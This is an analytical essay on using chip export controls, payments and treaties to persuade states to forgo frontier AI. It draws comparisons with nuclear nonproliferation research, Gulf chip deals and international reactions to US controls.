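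The draft treaty is the only one of the three under which a state would give up frontier AI. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Members must keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, in a facility that inspectors monitor. In return, they can keep using AI chips and buy more with a presumption of approval. Non-members face a presumption of denial, and according to the notes, members could also cut them off from rented chips and finished models.

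Any member may leave on a year's notice. During that year, it must hand over its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable, and other members may still attack its data centres if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. By the time it is free to race, it no longer has the equipment to do so. In Stafford and Trager's terms, the laggard loses the threat that would keep the leader sharing technology.

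The treaty protects China and the United States from this in other ways. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, where each has a veto. Both would also forgo frontier AI, so neither could use the other's restraint to pull ahead. An ordinary member such as India has no veto. The council can amend the treaty without its consent and can limit global production of AI chips, so India would have to trust two larger powers not to reduce what it was getting.

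In 2026 *How to Catch a GPU* proposed a similar bargain in its chip-tracking scheme. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project proposed the same year, instead offers each side the other's restraint in return for its own. According to Gan's summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, stop frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040.

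### What the Gulf states gave for chips

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the ruling family. Microsoft's president joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The American and Emirati governments were closely involved, and the companies gave them assurances about security. G42 had already begun to sell its holdings in Chinese companies, and it agreed to remove Chinese equipment, including Huawei hardware, from its operations.

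The United Arab Emirates therefore gave up Chinese technology in return for American technology. G42 did not promise to forgo frontier AI, and in September 2025 it helped release K2 Think, a reasoning model developed at a university in Abu Dhabi.

The bargain grew in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments announced a five-gigawatt campus of AI data centres. The Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home, and to tighten their rules against passing American technology to others. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. The licences that followed covered far fewer chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to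 buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

By the earlier method, 35,000 of those chips equal about 80,000 H100s. Measured against OpenAI's compute in 2025, they would give their owner about a 2% chance of reaching the frontier, assuming engineers as good as China's. The 100,000 chips a year in the reported agreement would give G42 a chance of about 9%. With V at $500 billion and a cost of $20 billion, an attempt would be worth nothing in the first case and about $25 billion in the second. V is presumably lower for a country this small, but more chips would still make an attempt more worthwhile. Chips given to a state for an unrelated concession could therefore create a reason to pay it for restraint where there was none before.

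The terms offered to the Emirates also changed quickly. Nine months after the Microsoft deal, the United States issued the diffusion rule, which would have capped the country's chip imports. Four months later, the Trump administration abandoned the rule and offered far more chips. Both changes resulted from American politics rather than from anything G42 had done.

Compared with the H200 licences for China, the Gulf agreements come closer to a paid deal, because the recipients' governments made commitments of their own. They show that a state will rebuild its supply chain and spend billions abroad to get chips. None of the published terms limits the size of the models that the Emirates or Saudi Arabia may train, so they are no evidence that either would accept such a limit. (Whether lifting a restriction counts as a reward at all is a separate question.)

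### Chips as payment

Paying a state in chips raises the odds of success that denying it chips had lowered. By the earlier method, odds of 10% correspond to about 250,000 H100s, measured against OpenAI's 1.7 million in 2025. If the leader paid the state $1.5 billion in chips, or about 45,000 more H100s, the state's odds would rise to 12%, and breaking the deal to make an attempt would be worth $40 billion instead of $30 billion.

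In Gan's main example of a pause that both sides observe, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. It takes that long because most of the follower's early progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. The deal holds as long as catching up would take at least 6.9 months. With less time to respond, preventing cheating would require more monitoring than the deal is worth to one side or the other.

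Installed compute keeps growing during the pause, so secret progress gets faster, and the deal fails after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the deal would last almost 32 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up from the same six-month lag in 4.4 months. On these figures, a leader that gave away enough chips to equalise compute would make the deal fail on the first day. The numbers are illustrative, and Gan takes the two countries' payoffs as given, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them.

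Monitoring can limit the damage. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so the draft treaty suggests connecting them with slow cables. The state could then serve finished models to its hospitals and businesses but not train new ones at scale. Belfield suggests building a similar limit into the chips, and another that would block frontier training runs until every party to the agreement had approved them. Until these features are developed, inspectors would have to check the cables and workloads in person, and under the draft treaty operators must switch off any chips whose use the inspectors can't verify.

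The leader can avoid the problem by keeping the chips and giving the state free computing time or free use of finished models. This barely improves the state's odds as long as the leader checks what runs on the chips. But it brings back the commitment problem, because computing time, like money, does not keep the state from falling behind. The leader can also withdraw access within days, as Washington showed with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

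The leader wants a payment that it can take back and that doesn't help the state build frontier AI, while the state wants one that it can keep and use to build if the leader breaks the deal. Monitored chips on the state's own territory are a possible compromise, because the state could replace the slow cables and start training within months if the leader broke the deal. That requires the state to keep the chips, but under the draft treaty any member that leaves loses them, whatever its reason. A fairer clause would let a state keep its chips if the leader broke the deal and make it surrender them if the state itself cheated. Both sides would then have to accept someone's judgment about which had happened.

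Chips are also an expensive way to maintain the state's threat. If the leader's compute doubles every six months, the state needs four times as many chips after a year to stay equally far behind, or about 760,000 more. At American prices, the extra chips would cost around $25 billion, nearly as much as the $30 billion the whole promise was worth.

In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader offers knowledge in exchange for restraint, and knowledge costs almost nothing to copy. They suggest that a leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. But in AI, much of this knowledge spreads without a deal. Companies publish models that were close to the frontier a few months earlier, and rivals train on the outputs of the models they don't publish. A laggard that can already get last year's methods for free has less reason to make concessions for them.

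## What nuclear cases show about pressure and payment

For more than half a century, governments have tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by withholding technology, threatening punishment and rewarding states that forgo the weapons. Enough states have tried to build the bomb, or decided against it, for researchers to compare these methods statistically.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

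The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970, and all but five states belong to it. As Gibbons (2021) describes the terms, states that already had nuclear weapons promised not to help others get them. The rest promised never to seek them and to sign agreements on safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting for nuclear material. In return, Article 4 confirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology. That can include plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, although both can also produce material for a bomb.

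Supplier controls cover part of this gap. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which dates from the 1970s, calls for safeguards on exports and a commitment to peaceful use. According to the political scientist Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the United States began requiring safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities in 1978, including those it had not supplied, and the group adopted the same requirement in 1992.

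A country that accepts the bargain still depends on its suppliers. In 2017, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the suppliers' group. A state caught building a bomb could lose the fuel for its power stations. The NPT system therefore works largely through conditional access, and suppliers reserve denial for the most sensitive equipment and for states that break the rules.

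### Whether civilian help leads to weapons

Rewarding a state with nuclear technology may also help it build a bomb. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) tested this with more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also faced military threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised these odds.

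Miller disagrees about nuclear power, finding that an energy programme did not make a state significantly more likely to start a weapons programme, or to get the bomb once it had started one. By 2009, 28 countries had built, started building or inherited power reactors without ever pursuing nuclear weapons. Seven of them, including Ukraine, inherited theirs at independence. Of the 17 countries that began pursuing nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009, only five had already begun an energy programme, and only Argentina had a power reactor running at the time.

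Miller's explanation is that nuclear power makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. Foreign suppliers and inspectors see more of what a state with nuclear power is doing, and sanctions would hurt it more. States that wanted secrecy often did not build nuclear power stations. Israel, for example, began building a reactor and a plutonium plant with French help in the late 1950s, and American intelligence did not learn of the weapons programme until a few years later.

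Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because Fuhrmann counted agreements, many of them unrelated to power stations, while Miller counted power reactors. In the price formula, help with technology raises p, the odds of success, but dependence on a supplier raises c, the cost of an attempt. Chips sent to a state under a deal would have both effects, and the Gulf states' chips could be an example.

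### Petrovics's comparison of policies

In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Ariel Petrovics asked which policies work on states that already have a weapons programme. Petrovics combined 14 datasets covering 1945 to 2012. Each observation records the policies one country faced in one year and what happened to its enrichment and plutonium plants the next year. A closure or a reduction in scale counts as rollback, and a new or larger plant counts as acceleration. The main comparison covers 954 country-years, with 77 rollbacks and 140 accelerations.

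In the table, the two middle columns give the raw frequencies without and with each policy. The last two show how each policy multiplied the odds after Petrovics adjusted for the other policies, the period and the state's own past behaviour. (The paper reports logarithms. The estimate of 0.59 for cooperation agreements, for instance, means that they multiplied the odds of rollback by e^0.59, or 1.8.)

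| Policy | Rollback, without → with | Acceleration, without → with | Odds of rollback | Odds of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian nuclear cooperation agreement | 5% → 12% | 14% → 15% | × 1.8* | × 1.2 |
| Limited defence agreement | 6% → 14% | 15% → 14% | × 1.8 | × 1.4 |
| New or closer diplomatic ties | 7% → 13% | 15% → 15% | × 1.2 | × 1.2 |
| Foreign aid | 9% → 6% | 16% → 13% | × 1.0 | × 1.2 |
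| Reduced diplomatic ties | 6% → 11% | 16% → 13% | × 1.3 | × 0.7 |
| Sanctions over the nuclear programme | 9% → 6% | 14% → 16% | × 1.3 | × 1.1 |
| Explicit military threat | 8% → 8% | 14% → 23% | × 1.3 | × 2.2 |
| Military dispute | 6% → 9% | 10% → 16% | × 2.8* | × 1.9* |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Petrovics concludes that lasting offers of cooperation work best and that coercion most often backfires. The suggested reason is that states read each other's policies as signs of intent. An agreement to cooperate for years makes the other side look less dangerous, while a threat gives the state another reason to want a bomb (which raises V in the price formula). According to a Belfer Center summary of Petrovics's wider research, cooperation works best when a rival power offers it, which would be encouraging for a deal between the United States and China.

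Military disputes had the largest effect on the rollback of nuclear programs, partly because bombing a plant counts as rollback, but they also made acceleration more likely. Cooperation agreements were the only policy with a significant effect on rollback and no significant effect on acceleration. Sanctions had no significant effect on either. The result for explicit threats is based on 26 country-years, six of which led to acceleration.

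Even the result for cooperation agreements is fragile. When Petrovics compared each state only with itself in other years, the effect on the odds of rollback fell from a factor of 1.8 to 1.5 and was no longer statistically significant. Petrovics attributes this to the small number of events in each state. That may be right, but the states that signed agreements may also have been the most likely to cut back anyway.

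The sample also includes established nuclear powers, and closing an old enrichment plant in one of them is very different from a state giving up on getting a bomb. The paper's list of all states with nuclear facilities contains 103 years of rollback, of which the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China account for 58. Other states account for only 45, so at least 32 of the 77 rollbacks in the main comparison must come from the five nuclear powers.

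None of the ten policies in the study is an export control. Sanctions are the most similar, but they punish a state by cutting its trade in general, while a chip control withholds the chips it needs to build frontier AI. Foreign aid is also a poor stand-in for paid renunciation, because the data cover aid given for any purpose. The study therefore offers some support for rewarding states with lasting cooperation, but it doesn't show that denying them chips backfires.

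### States that never start

Petrovics's data also can't show whether sanctions persuade states not to start a weapons programme. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that this is mainly how sanctions work. In the late 1970s Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, and the United States began to impose them regularly. States that depended on the United States for trade or protection could see what they would lose by starting a programme, and most didn't start one. Those that went ahead were isolated regimes with little to lose, so the sanctions the United States imposed usually failed.

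Nicholas Miller of Brown University found support for this in data on countries from 1950 to 2000. He notes that nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. The threat sometimes worked even on programmes already under way. South Korea and Taiwan both stopped theirs rather than damage their ties with Washington.

In the price formula, such a threat adds a loss, L, which the state expects to suffer if it tries:

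$$m = \max(0,\; pV - c - L).$$

Without controls, the state in the running example could ask for $30 billion. If it expected to lose $30 billion in trade by trying to build frontier AI, it couldn't ask for anything. The threatened loss wouldn't have to involve chips. A threat that works also costs the United States little, because it never has to carry the threat out and its companies keep selling. Chip controls cost American companies sales from the first day, and they apply to China whether or not it is trying to build frontier AI. Miller's evidence therefore supports conditional access better than it supports current US controls.

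The nuclear cases also suggest caution about judging chip controls by their effect on China alone, since China was always going to be among the hardest states to stop. If controls led a less determined government not to start, there would be no failed project or missed deadline to observe. But few other states have realistic odds of reaching the frontier, so there may not be many of these hidden successes.

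The threat of sanctions may also be weakening. *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, a CNAS report written with CSIS, predicts that countries will find more ways around sanctions and that future targets will be better able to retaliate. China's controls on rare earths have already shown one form retaliation can take.

### When the technology gets old

Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, concludes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could now build the basic 1960s gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium, without foreign help or any material that export controls could stop. His team looked at 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Technology was once a barrier, but that barrier faded during the 1970s and 1980s.

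Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with very few people and resources. According to a passage quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million. The remaining difficulty is running a research programme, which Kemp thinks is why Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed.

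Yet most of the countries that developed centrifuges, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp attributes this to good relations with the United States and norms against nuclear weapons, and wants governments to focus on why states want the bomb rather than on the supply of parts. In the terms used here, p rose for many states, but V was too low, or L too high, for them to build a bomb.

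Kemp's argument depends on the goal staying fixed. Uranium enriched in a 1960s centrifuge can still be used in a bomb, so a state that improves slowly will eventually be able to build one. But the frontier in AI keeps advancing. If the largest training runs grow fivefold each year, a state whose resources double each year falls further behind, even as it surpasses everything that was at the frontier when it began.

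A deal that sets a fixed limit is more vulnerable. About 330 H100s, running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in three months. At the 2025 price in the treaty's notes, they would cost around $10 million, half of Kemp's figure for a centrifuge plant. A state can't make H100s in a workshop, so export controls can still slow it down. But China could reach the ceiling with roughly twice as many of Huawei's newest chips, and Huawei makes over a million AI chips a year. Enforcing a limit this low on China would require an agreement with inspections, because export controls could not do it.

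### When states make deals

If a state has to be paid, the timing of the offer affects the price. Earlier work by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe found that late deals cost more. Their *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018) develops a fuller theory, in which a deal is possible only if the two sides would otherwise end up in a damaging conflict. A deal is most likely early, when the nuclear programme is rudimentary, or late, when others believe it is close to success.

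The threat needed to enforce a deal depends on how far the state's nuclear programme has advanced. Early on, sanctions are enough. Near the end, the other side has to be ready to attack at once and has to offer more, because the state is giving up something it nearly has. In the middle, sanctions may no longer deter the state, while an attack may not yet seem urgent. A state that expects a generous late offer will turn down an early one and keep building. Bas and Coe tested these predictions against past deals over nuclear programmes and found support for them.

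Volpe places the best time to bargain earlier, when a state can first produce bomb material. Bas and Coe would answer that a harsher threat makes even a late promise believable. Both accounts fit the many cases in which governments have used their nuclear potential to bargain. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea used it to seek more military help from Washington, and Japan used the prospect of a bomb in negotiations over the return of Okinawa.

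North Korea is an example of a late deal. By 1992 inspectors thought it had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Two years later, when American military action was a real possibility, it signed the Agreed Framework, which promised it two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The agreement did avert a war, though Lawrence notes that American analysts have often dismissed it as appeasement that was bound to fail. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that the inspections succeeded by exposing North Korea's violations, since the treaty never gave inspectors the power to enforce it.

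Iran's case shows that the paying side can abandon a deal. Iran suspended enrichment during talks with European governments in 2003, resumed when the talks broke down in 2005, and signed a deal with six powers in 2015. The United States left that deal in 2018. Miller (2019) urged Washington to make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, and to stop withholding it over unrelated disputes. In June 2025, Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites.

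If AI followed the same pattern, controls could do harm by setting a state back from near the frontier to a middle stage, where deals are least likely. Stafford and Trager's model contains a similar danger, for different reasons. But Bas and Coe's late deals depend on a credible threat of immediate attack, which would be hard to make against China because it has nuclear weapons. A late deal with China would need another form of enforcement, such as the threat of returning to a race.

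### Why the causes are hard to separate

Only 17 states pursued nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009, by the count Miller uses. They differed in wealth, enemies and type of government, and each faced several nonproliferation policies at once. Bell (2023) lists the policies that the United States alone has used: alliances, troops, arms sales, sanctions, civilian nuclear trade, treaties, sabotage, threats of war and direct deals. With so few states and so many combinations of policies, there are few comparable cases for a statistical model to use.

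A book chapter discussed in the Arms Control Association's *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* attributes West Germany's 1969 decision to join the NPT to a mixture of penalties and incentives. The case therefore can't show whether the penalties alone would have been enough. South Korea poses the same problem, because the protection that Washington threatened to withdraw was a benefit it had already been providing.

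Governments threaten states they fear and cooperate with states they trust, so cooperation will tend to look successful even if it changes nothing. A government that has privately decided to give up its programme is a good candidate for a civilian nuclear agreement, and the agreement may then get credit for that decision. Petrovics looks at plants in the year after each policy, so the policy always comes before the outcome, but an earlier decision by the government could still explain both.

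Miller's result has a different weakness, which is that the threat of sanctions is only one possible explanation for the fall in new weapons programmes after 1980. The NPT was also gaining members, and states that badly wanted a bomb had already had decades to start a programme. Miller's finding that dependence on the United States predicts restraint supports the sanctions explanation, because a general change in attitudes would not by itself make dependent states more restrained than others. But dependent states often had American protection too, and so had less need for a bomb.

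### Where AI differs

States can profit from frontier AI in a way they could not from a nuclear bomb. The NPT could offer them the profitable part of nuclear technology, electricity, while they gave up weapons. AI is harder to divide this way, because a model that writes software for a bank may also be able to break into one. The nearest equivalent to supplying reactor fuel is giving states access to finished models that the supplier controls, but a state that accepts this still gives up the income from selling its own. Security guarantees are also a weaker substitute for AI than for nuclear weapons. An American guarantee reduced Japan's need for a bomb, but it would not replace the profits of a Japanese frontier lab.

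**Companies build frontier AI.** Nuclear weapons programmes belong to governments, so a government that ended one was stopping the work of its own employees. A government that renounced frontier AI would have to stop private companies, and might have to compensate them. Their engineers could take jobs abroad, where the promise might not apply. In the states that would pay, the companies that sell chips and models have their own reasons to support or oppose a deal. Governments also faced commercial pressure to sell nuclear technology, but the product was power stations rather than the weapons the treaty was meant to prevent.

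**Chips go out of date quickly,** so cutting off supply puts more pressure on a state than it did in the nuclear cases. A state that gets no new chips soon falls too far behind to compete, but one with a working centrifuge plant or a few bombs does not fall behind in the same way when its suppliers cut it off. The rapid turnover also makes the effects of export controls harder to study. Researchers could follow nuclear programmes for decades, while a chip rule may change several times before its results appear.

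**China, the main target of export controls, is much less dependent on the United States.** South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programmes because they relied on the United States for their defence. China relies on American chip designs, but it doesn't need American protection, and the United States needs Chinese rare earths. A middle-sized ally that wanted to build frontier AI would be much more like South Korea or Taiwan, but its chance of succeeding would usually be low to begin with, so the price of paying it to hold back would be low too.

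## Whether denial and payment are seen as legitimate

If Washington offered to lift its chip controls in return for a promise of restraint, it would probably call the offer a reward, while Beijing might call it an offer to stop a punishment. In *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), the political scientist David Baldwin proposed distinguishing rewards from punishments by what the other side expected just before the offer or threat. Anything better is a reward and anything worse is a punishment, so a $100 bonus is not a reward to someone who expected $200.

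Withholding something therefore counts as a punishment only if the other side expected to get it. Most Chinese companies had been free to buy American AI chips until 2022, so the first controls were a punishment by this test, whatever the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intended. The table also shows the results of this test for some later decisions, based on guesses about what the other side expected.

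| | What the state probably expected | What Washington did | By Baldwin's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, October 2022 | To keep buying the best chips | Restricted them | Punishment |
| India, January 2025 | As many chips as it could pay for | Announced a cap of 49,900 H100s | Punishment, if it planned to buy more |
| Solomon Islands, January 2025 | Very few chips | Announced the same cap | Neither |
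| United Arab Emirates, May 2025 | A cap or slow licences | Discussed 500,000 chips a year | Reward |
| China, December 2025 | Nothing better than the H20 | Allowed the H200 under licence | Reward |

Outsiders can easily misjudge these expectations. Baldwin points out that many Americans saw their foreign aid as a reward when many recipients did not. The H200 may be a similar case, since Beijing held most of the chips in Hong Kong.

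### Tipping the boat

Baldwin gives the example of two people in a boat, one of whom offers to stop tipping it if the other will row. The offer is a reward only if the boat is already tipping, so the first person tips it to have something to offer.

Chip controls can work the same way. In the running example, a state that had never faced controls could ask for $30 billion. With controls, and with the distrust they caused, its price was $10 billion. Suppose its companies would also earn $10 billion from the chips they can no longer buy. Washington could then offer to resume sales instead of paying cash, and Nvidia would profit from the deal. Denial would have lowered the price and also supplied the means of paying it. (Inspectors would have to check that nobody used the chips for frontier training, since the state's odds would rise again.)

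The state has received a reward by Baldwin's test, because it no longer expected to get the chips. But it ends up with the access it had before the controls and has given up the freedom to build frontier AI. A government that still compares its position with the one it had before the controls would see no gain in the offer and might turn it down. Other governments could also learn that it is risky to depend on a supplier that can restrict sales and then demand concessions for resuming them.

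### What promises and threats cost

Baldwin notes that promises cost more when they succeed, while threats cost more when they fail. If the leader promised $30 billion for restraint, it would owe the money only if the other state complied. If it instead threatened to cut off trade, and doing so would cost it $10 billion, it would bear that cost only if the other state refused and it carried out the threat.

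| Chance that the state complies | Average cost of the promise | Average cost of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3 billion | $9 billion |
| 25% | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 90% | $27 billion | $1 billion |

Baldwin concludes that a government has more reason to use promises when it expects to fail, and threats when the other side will probably comply anyway. Governments enforce their laws with threats for this reason. Most people obey, and it is cheaper to punish the few who don't than to reward everyone who does. Applied to AI, this would mean using threats with the many states that have poor odds of reaching the frontier and offers with China, since an offer that China rejected would cost nothing. (The table leaves out the harm the leader would suffer if the state went ahead, which may matter more than either cost.)

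Chip controls already in force don't fit either column, because they cost American companies sales whatever China does.

### The case for denial and the case against it

The simplest defence of denial is that a seller may refuse to sell. Baldwin notes that most societies make it much harder to take someone's property than to add to it. Export controls take nothing that China owned. Chinese companies lost chips they expected to buy, but that expectation gave them no right to the chips, just as a regular customer has no claim against the owner when a shop closes.

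The defence that sellers may choose their customers would be stronger if the seller were the one refusing. Nvidia wants to sell, but the US government stops it. Washington also restricts chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that when BIS abandoned the diffusion rule in May 2025, it also issued guidance on the use of Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world. Those chips come from China, so an American seller's right to choose its customers can't justify restrictions on them.

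States are also entitled to protect their own security, and trade law has an exception for this. When it announced the diffusion rule, the White House said that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and conduct mass surveillance (quoted in Law Society of Ireland, *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU*, 2025). This is a persuasive reason to deny chips to a military rival, but it is harder to apply to Poland or Switzerland, unless the worry is that their companies would pass the chips on.

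A third defence is that a state can't demand payment for not creating a danger. A factory owner has no right to charge the neighbours for not poisoning a river. If frontier AI endangers everyone, a state that refrains from building it is only doing what it should do anyway. But the American government is in a poor position to make this argument while American companies go on building. The comparison also leaves out what a state gives up by not building frontier AI, such as medical research and a software industry.

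Critics of the controls object that one state wrote them for its own advantage, that they bind companies in countries that never agreed to them, and that they hold others back while the leader keeps developing AI. American officials have strengthened the first objection by naming leadership in AI among their aims. The objection about consent applies to almost any unilateral control, including China's. In October 2025 China announced controls on goods made abroad with certain Chinese materials or technology. Mayer Brown (2025) compares their terms to the American foreign direct product rule and says they cover many commercial goods regardless of security use. China presented the controls partly as a response to new American restrictions and later suspended them, but it doesn't reject such rules on principle.

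The hardest objection to answer is that the leader continues developing frontier AI while the other side stops. A government could answer the complaint about consent by negotiating with its allies, and the complaint about advantage by letting an international body decide who gets chips, but neither step would resolve this objection. The draft treaty on superintelligence avoids the problem because the United States and China would both stop.

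### Objections to payment

Baldwin expects demands to be easier to justify when backed by rewards than by punishments, but suggests that international politics may be an exception. Many people would think it more moral to deter a nuclear attack by threatening retaliation than by paying the attacker. After North Korea seized the US Navy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, it was "unthinkable" that President Johnson would offer to buy it back. An American president who proposed paying China to stop building AI would probably face the same reaction at home.

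Payment may also encourage blackmail. Baldwin argues that if a government is known for buying off its opponents, others have a reason to become opponents. For frontier AI, this danger seems limited to the handful of states that can believably threaten to build it, or could make such a threat believable by investing a few billion dollars.

The recipient may see the payment as a bribe to accept permanent inferiority. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that "sharing" AI's benefits may reproduce dependence on the United States and China and press poorer countries to pick one of them as a supplier. They note that countries that supplied genetic resources for research in the rich world usually didn't get the promised benefits, such as access to pandemic products. Space exploration, they say, also left poorer countries behind, despite the call to conduct it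 for the benefit of all humankind. The article gives no figures, so it doesn't show how often such deals fail, but a government that remembers a few broken promises will want a firmer guarantee.

Wiaterek and Snoeij want poorer countries to use their bargaining power where they have it. India, as OpenAI's second-largest market, could ask for the means to develop frontier systems locally as well as access to finished ones. That would be a fairer exchange from India's point of view, but it would defeat the purpose of a deal in which India renounced frontier AI.

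Payment can also become a way to pressure the recipient. Dennis and colleagues note that people who care about self-determination see this as a fault, while the government that pays may see it as an advantage. By Baldwin's test, a payment of $1.5 billion is a reward in the first year, but if the state has built it into its budget by the tenth, a threat to stop paying is a threat to punish.

The threat to stop a yearly payment makes the deal enforceable, so the deal can't simply remove that threat. The agreement could limit the grounds for stopping, letting the payer withhold money over a secret training run but not over a vote at the United Nations.

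*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes redistributing AI's gains and transferring technology while limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. It describes the benefits as a fair distribution "under conditions of safety", which sounds much less like a bribe. But if poorer countries have a claim to the benefits anyway, a leading state that withholds them until those countries promise restraint is coercing them.

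### What governments said about the diffusion rule

China objected to the diffusion rule on behalf of the developing world. The day after BIS announced the rule, the spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the United States "chooses to split the world into tiers" to maintain its supremacy, and that the real purpose was to deprive developing countries of the right to make their own scientific progress (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*, 2025). The commerce ministry complained more narrowly that the rule would create obstacles for other countries trading normally with China (Global Times, *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules*).

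Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reports that the rule would have restricted 17 members of the European Union. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and of damage to the three countries' AI industries.

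The Europeans were objecting to their own place in the rule. In both statements they asked for talks, and they did not question Washington's right to keep chips from countries that do pose a risk. Moving the excluded members to the top tier would have met most of these complaints without giving China any chips. Virkkunen used almost the same words in June 2026, when the US order on two of Anthropic's models cut off European users (China Daily (2026)).

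Singapore hardly complained. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament that the country was "in good company" in the second tier and would keep working with the suppliers to get enough chips (Balakrishnan 2025, *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question*). He declined to discuss exact numbers, saying it would compromise Singapore's negotiating position. A government may keep its objections to itself while negotiating, so the mild tone doesn't show that Singapore thought the rule was fair.

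### China at the World Trade Organization and the United Nations

China challenged the first US chip controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 12 December 2022. The US Trade Representative's office says the disputed measures cover advanced chips, supercomputers, chipmaking equipment and related services. *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* reports that China's commerce ministry called the case a necessary way to defend its legitimate interests and said the controls threatened global supply chains.

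When China requested WTO consultations over the controls, the United States replied that the WTO is "not the appropriate forum" for national security issues, in a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions*. The United States holds that the WTO cannot review such issues. If that is right, no trade court can rule on whether the controls are lawful, and each side can go on asserting its view. China's request was only the first step in a dispute, so it is evidence of China's view rather than of what the law requires.

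The UN General Assembly has adopted China's resolution on the peaceful use of technology four times since 2021. The first, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The supporters made up 60% of those voting for or against, but about 40% of the UN's 193 members. They voted ten months before the first US rule on AI chips, so they can't have been reacting to it, and many governments already disliked export restrictions in general.

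The UN General Assembly (2024) adopted a later version under the same title. Its members expressed concern at "undue and increasing restrictions on exports" to developing countries and said that proliferation was best dealt with through universal agreements that states negotiate together. They also said that no state should abuse its right to peaceful technology for proliferation. The text doesn't mention AI. They urged governments not to maintain restrictions that conflict with their international obligations, but the United States believes its controls are lawful, so it could comply without changing them.

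The UN General Assembly's record of the 2024 draft lists 28 sponsors, including Nigeria, Pakistan, Rwanda, Cuba and Russia. India, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, the states with the most at stake in AI chips, did not sponsor the complaint, though any of them could still have voted for it.

In 2026 China explicitly tied the resolution to AI. After the General Assembly adopted it again on 4 December, Guo criticised the abuse of export controls and the building of a technological "iron curtain" (万 and 曹 (2026), *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*). Guo said it had passed by a large majority but gave no figures. In the new text, the Assembly asks states to protect developing countries' right to peaceful technology (Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026)).

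China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that exclusive "small circles" help a few powers monopolize technology and harm small and medium-sized states (Jiemian News, *中方强调AI发展不应政治化*, 2026). In November, Fu again warned against stretching the concept of national security too far (Xinhua, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026).

China also has something to offer these states. Fu (2026) said in *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* that a UN group China runs with Zambia had brought nearly 200 representatives to AI workshops, and called for more cooperation in computing power. Tao and Sun (2026) report in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* that 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July.

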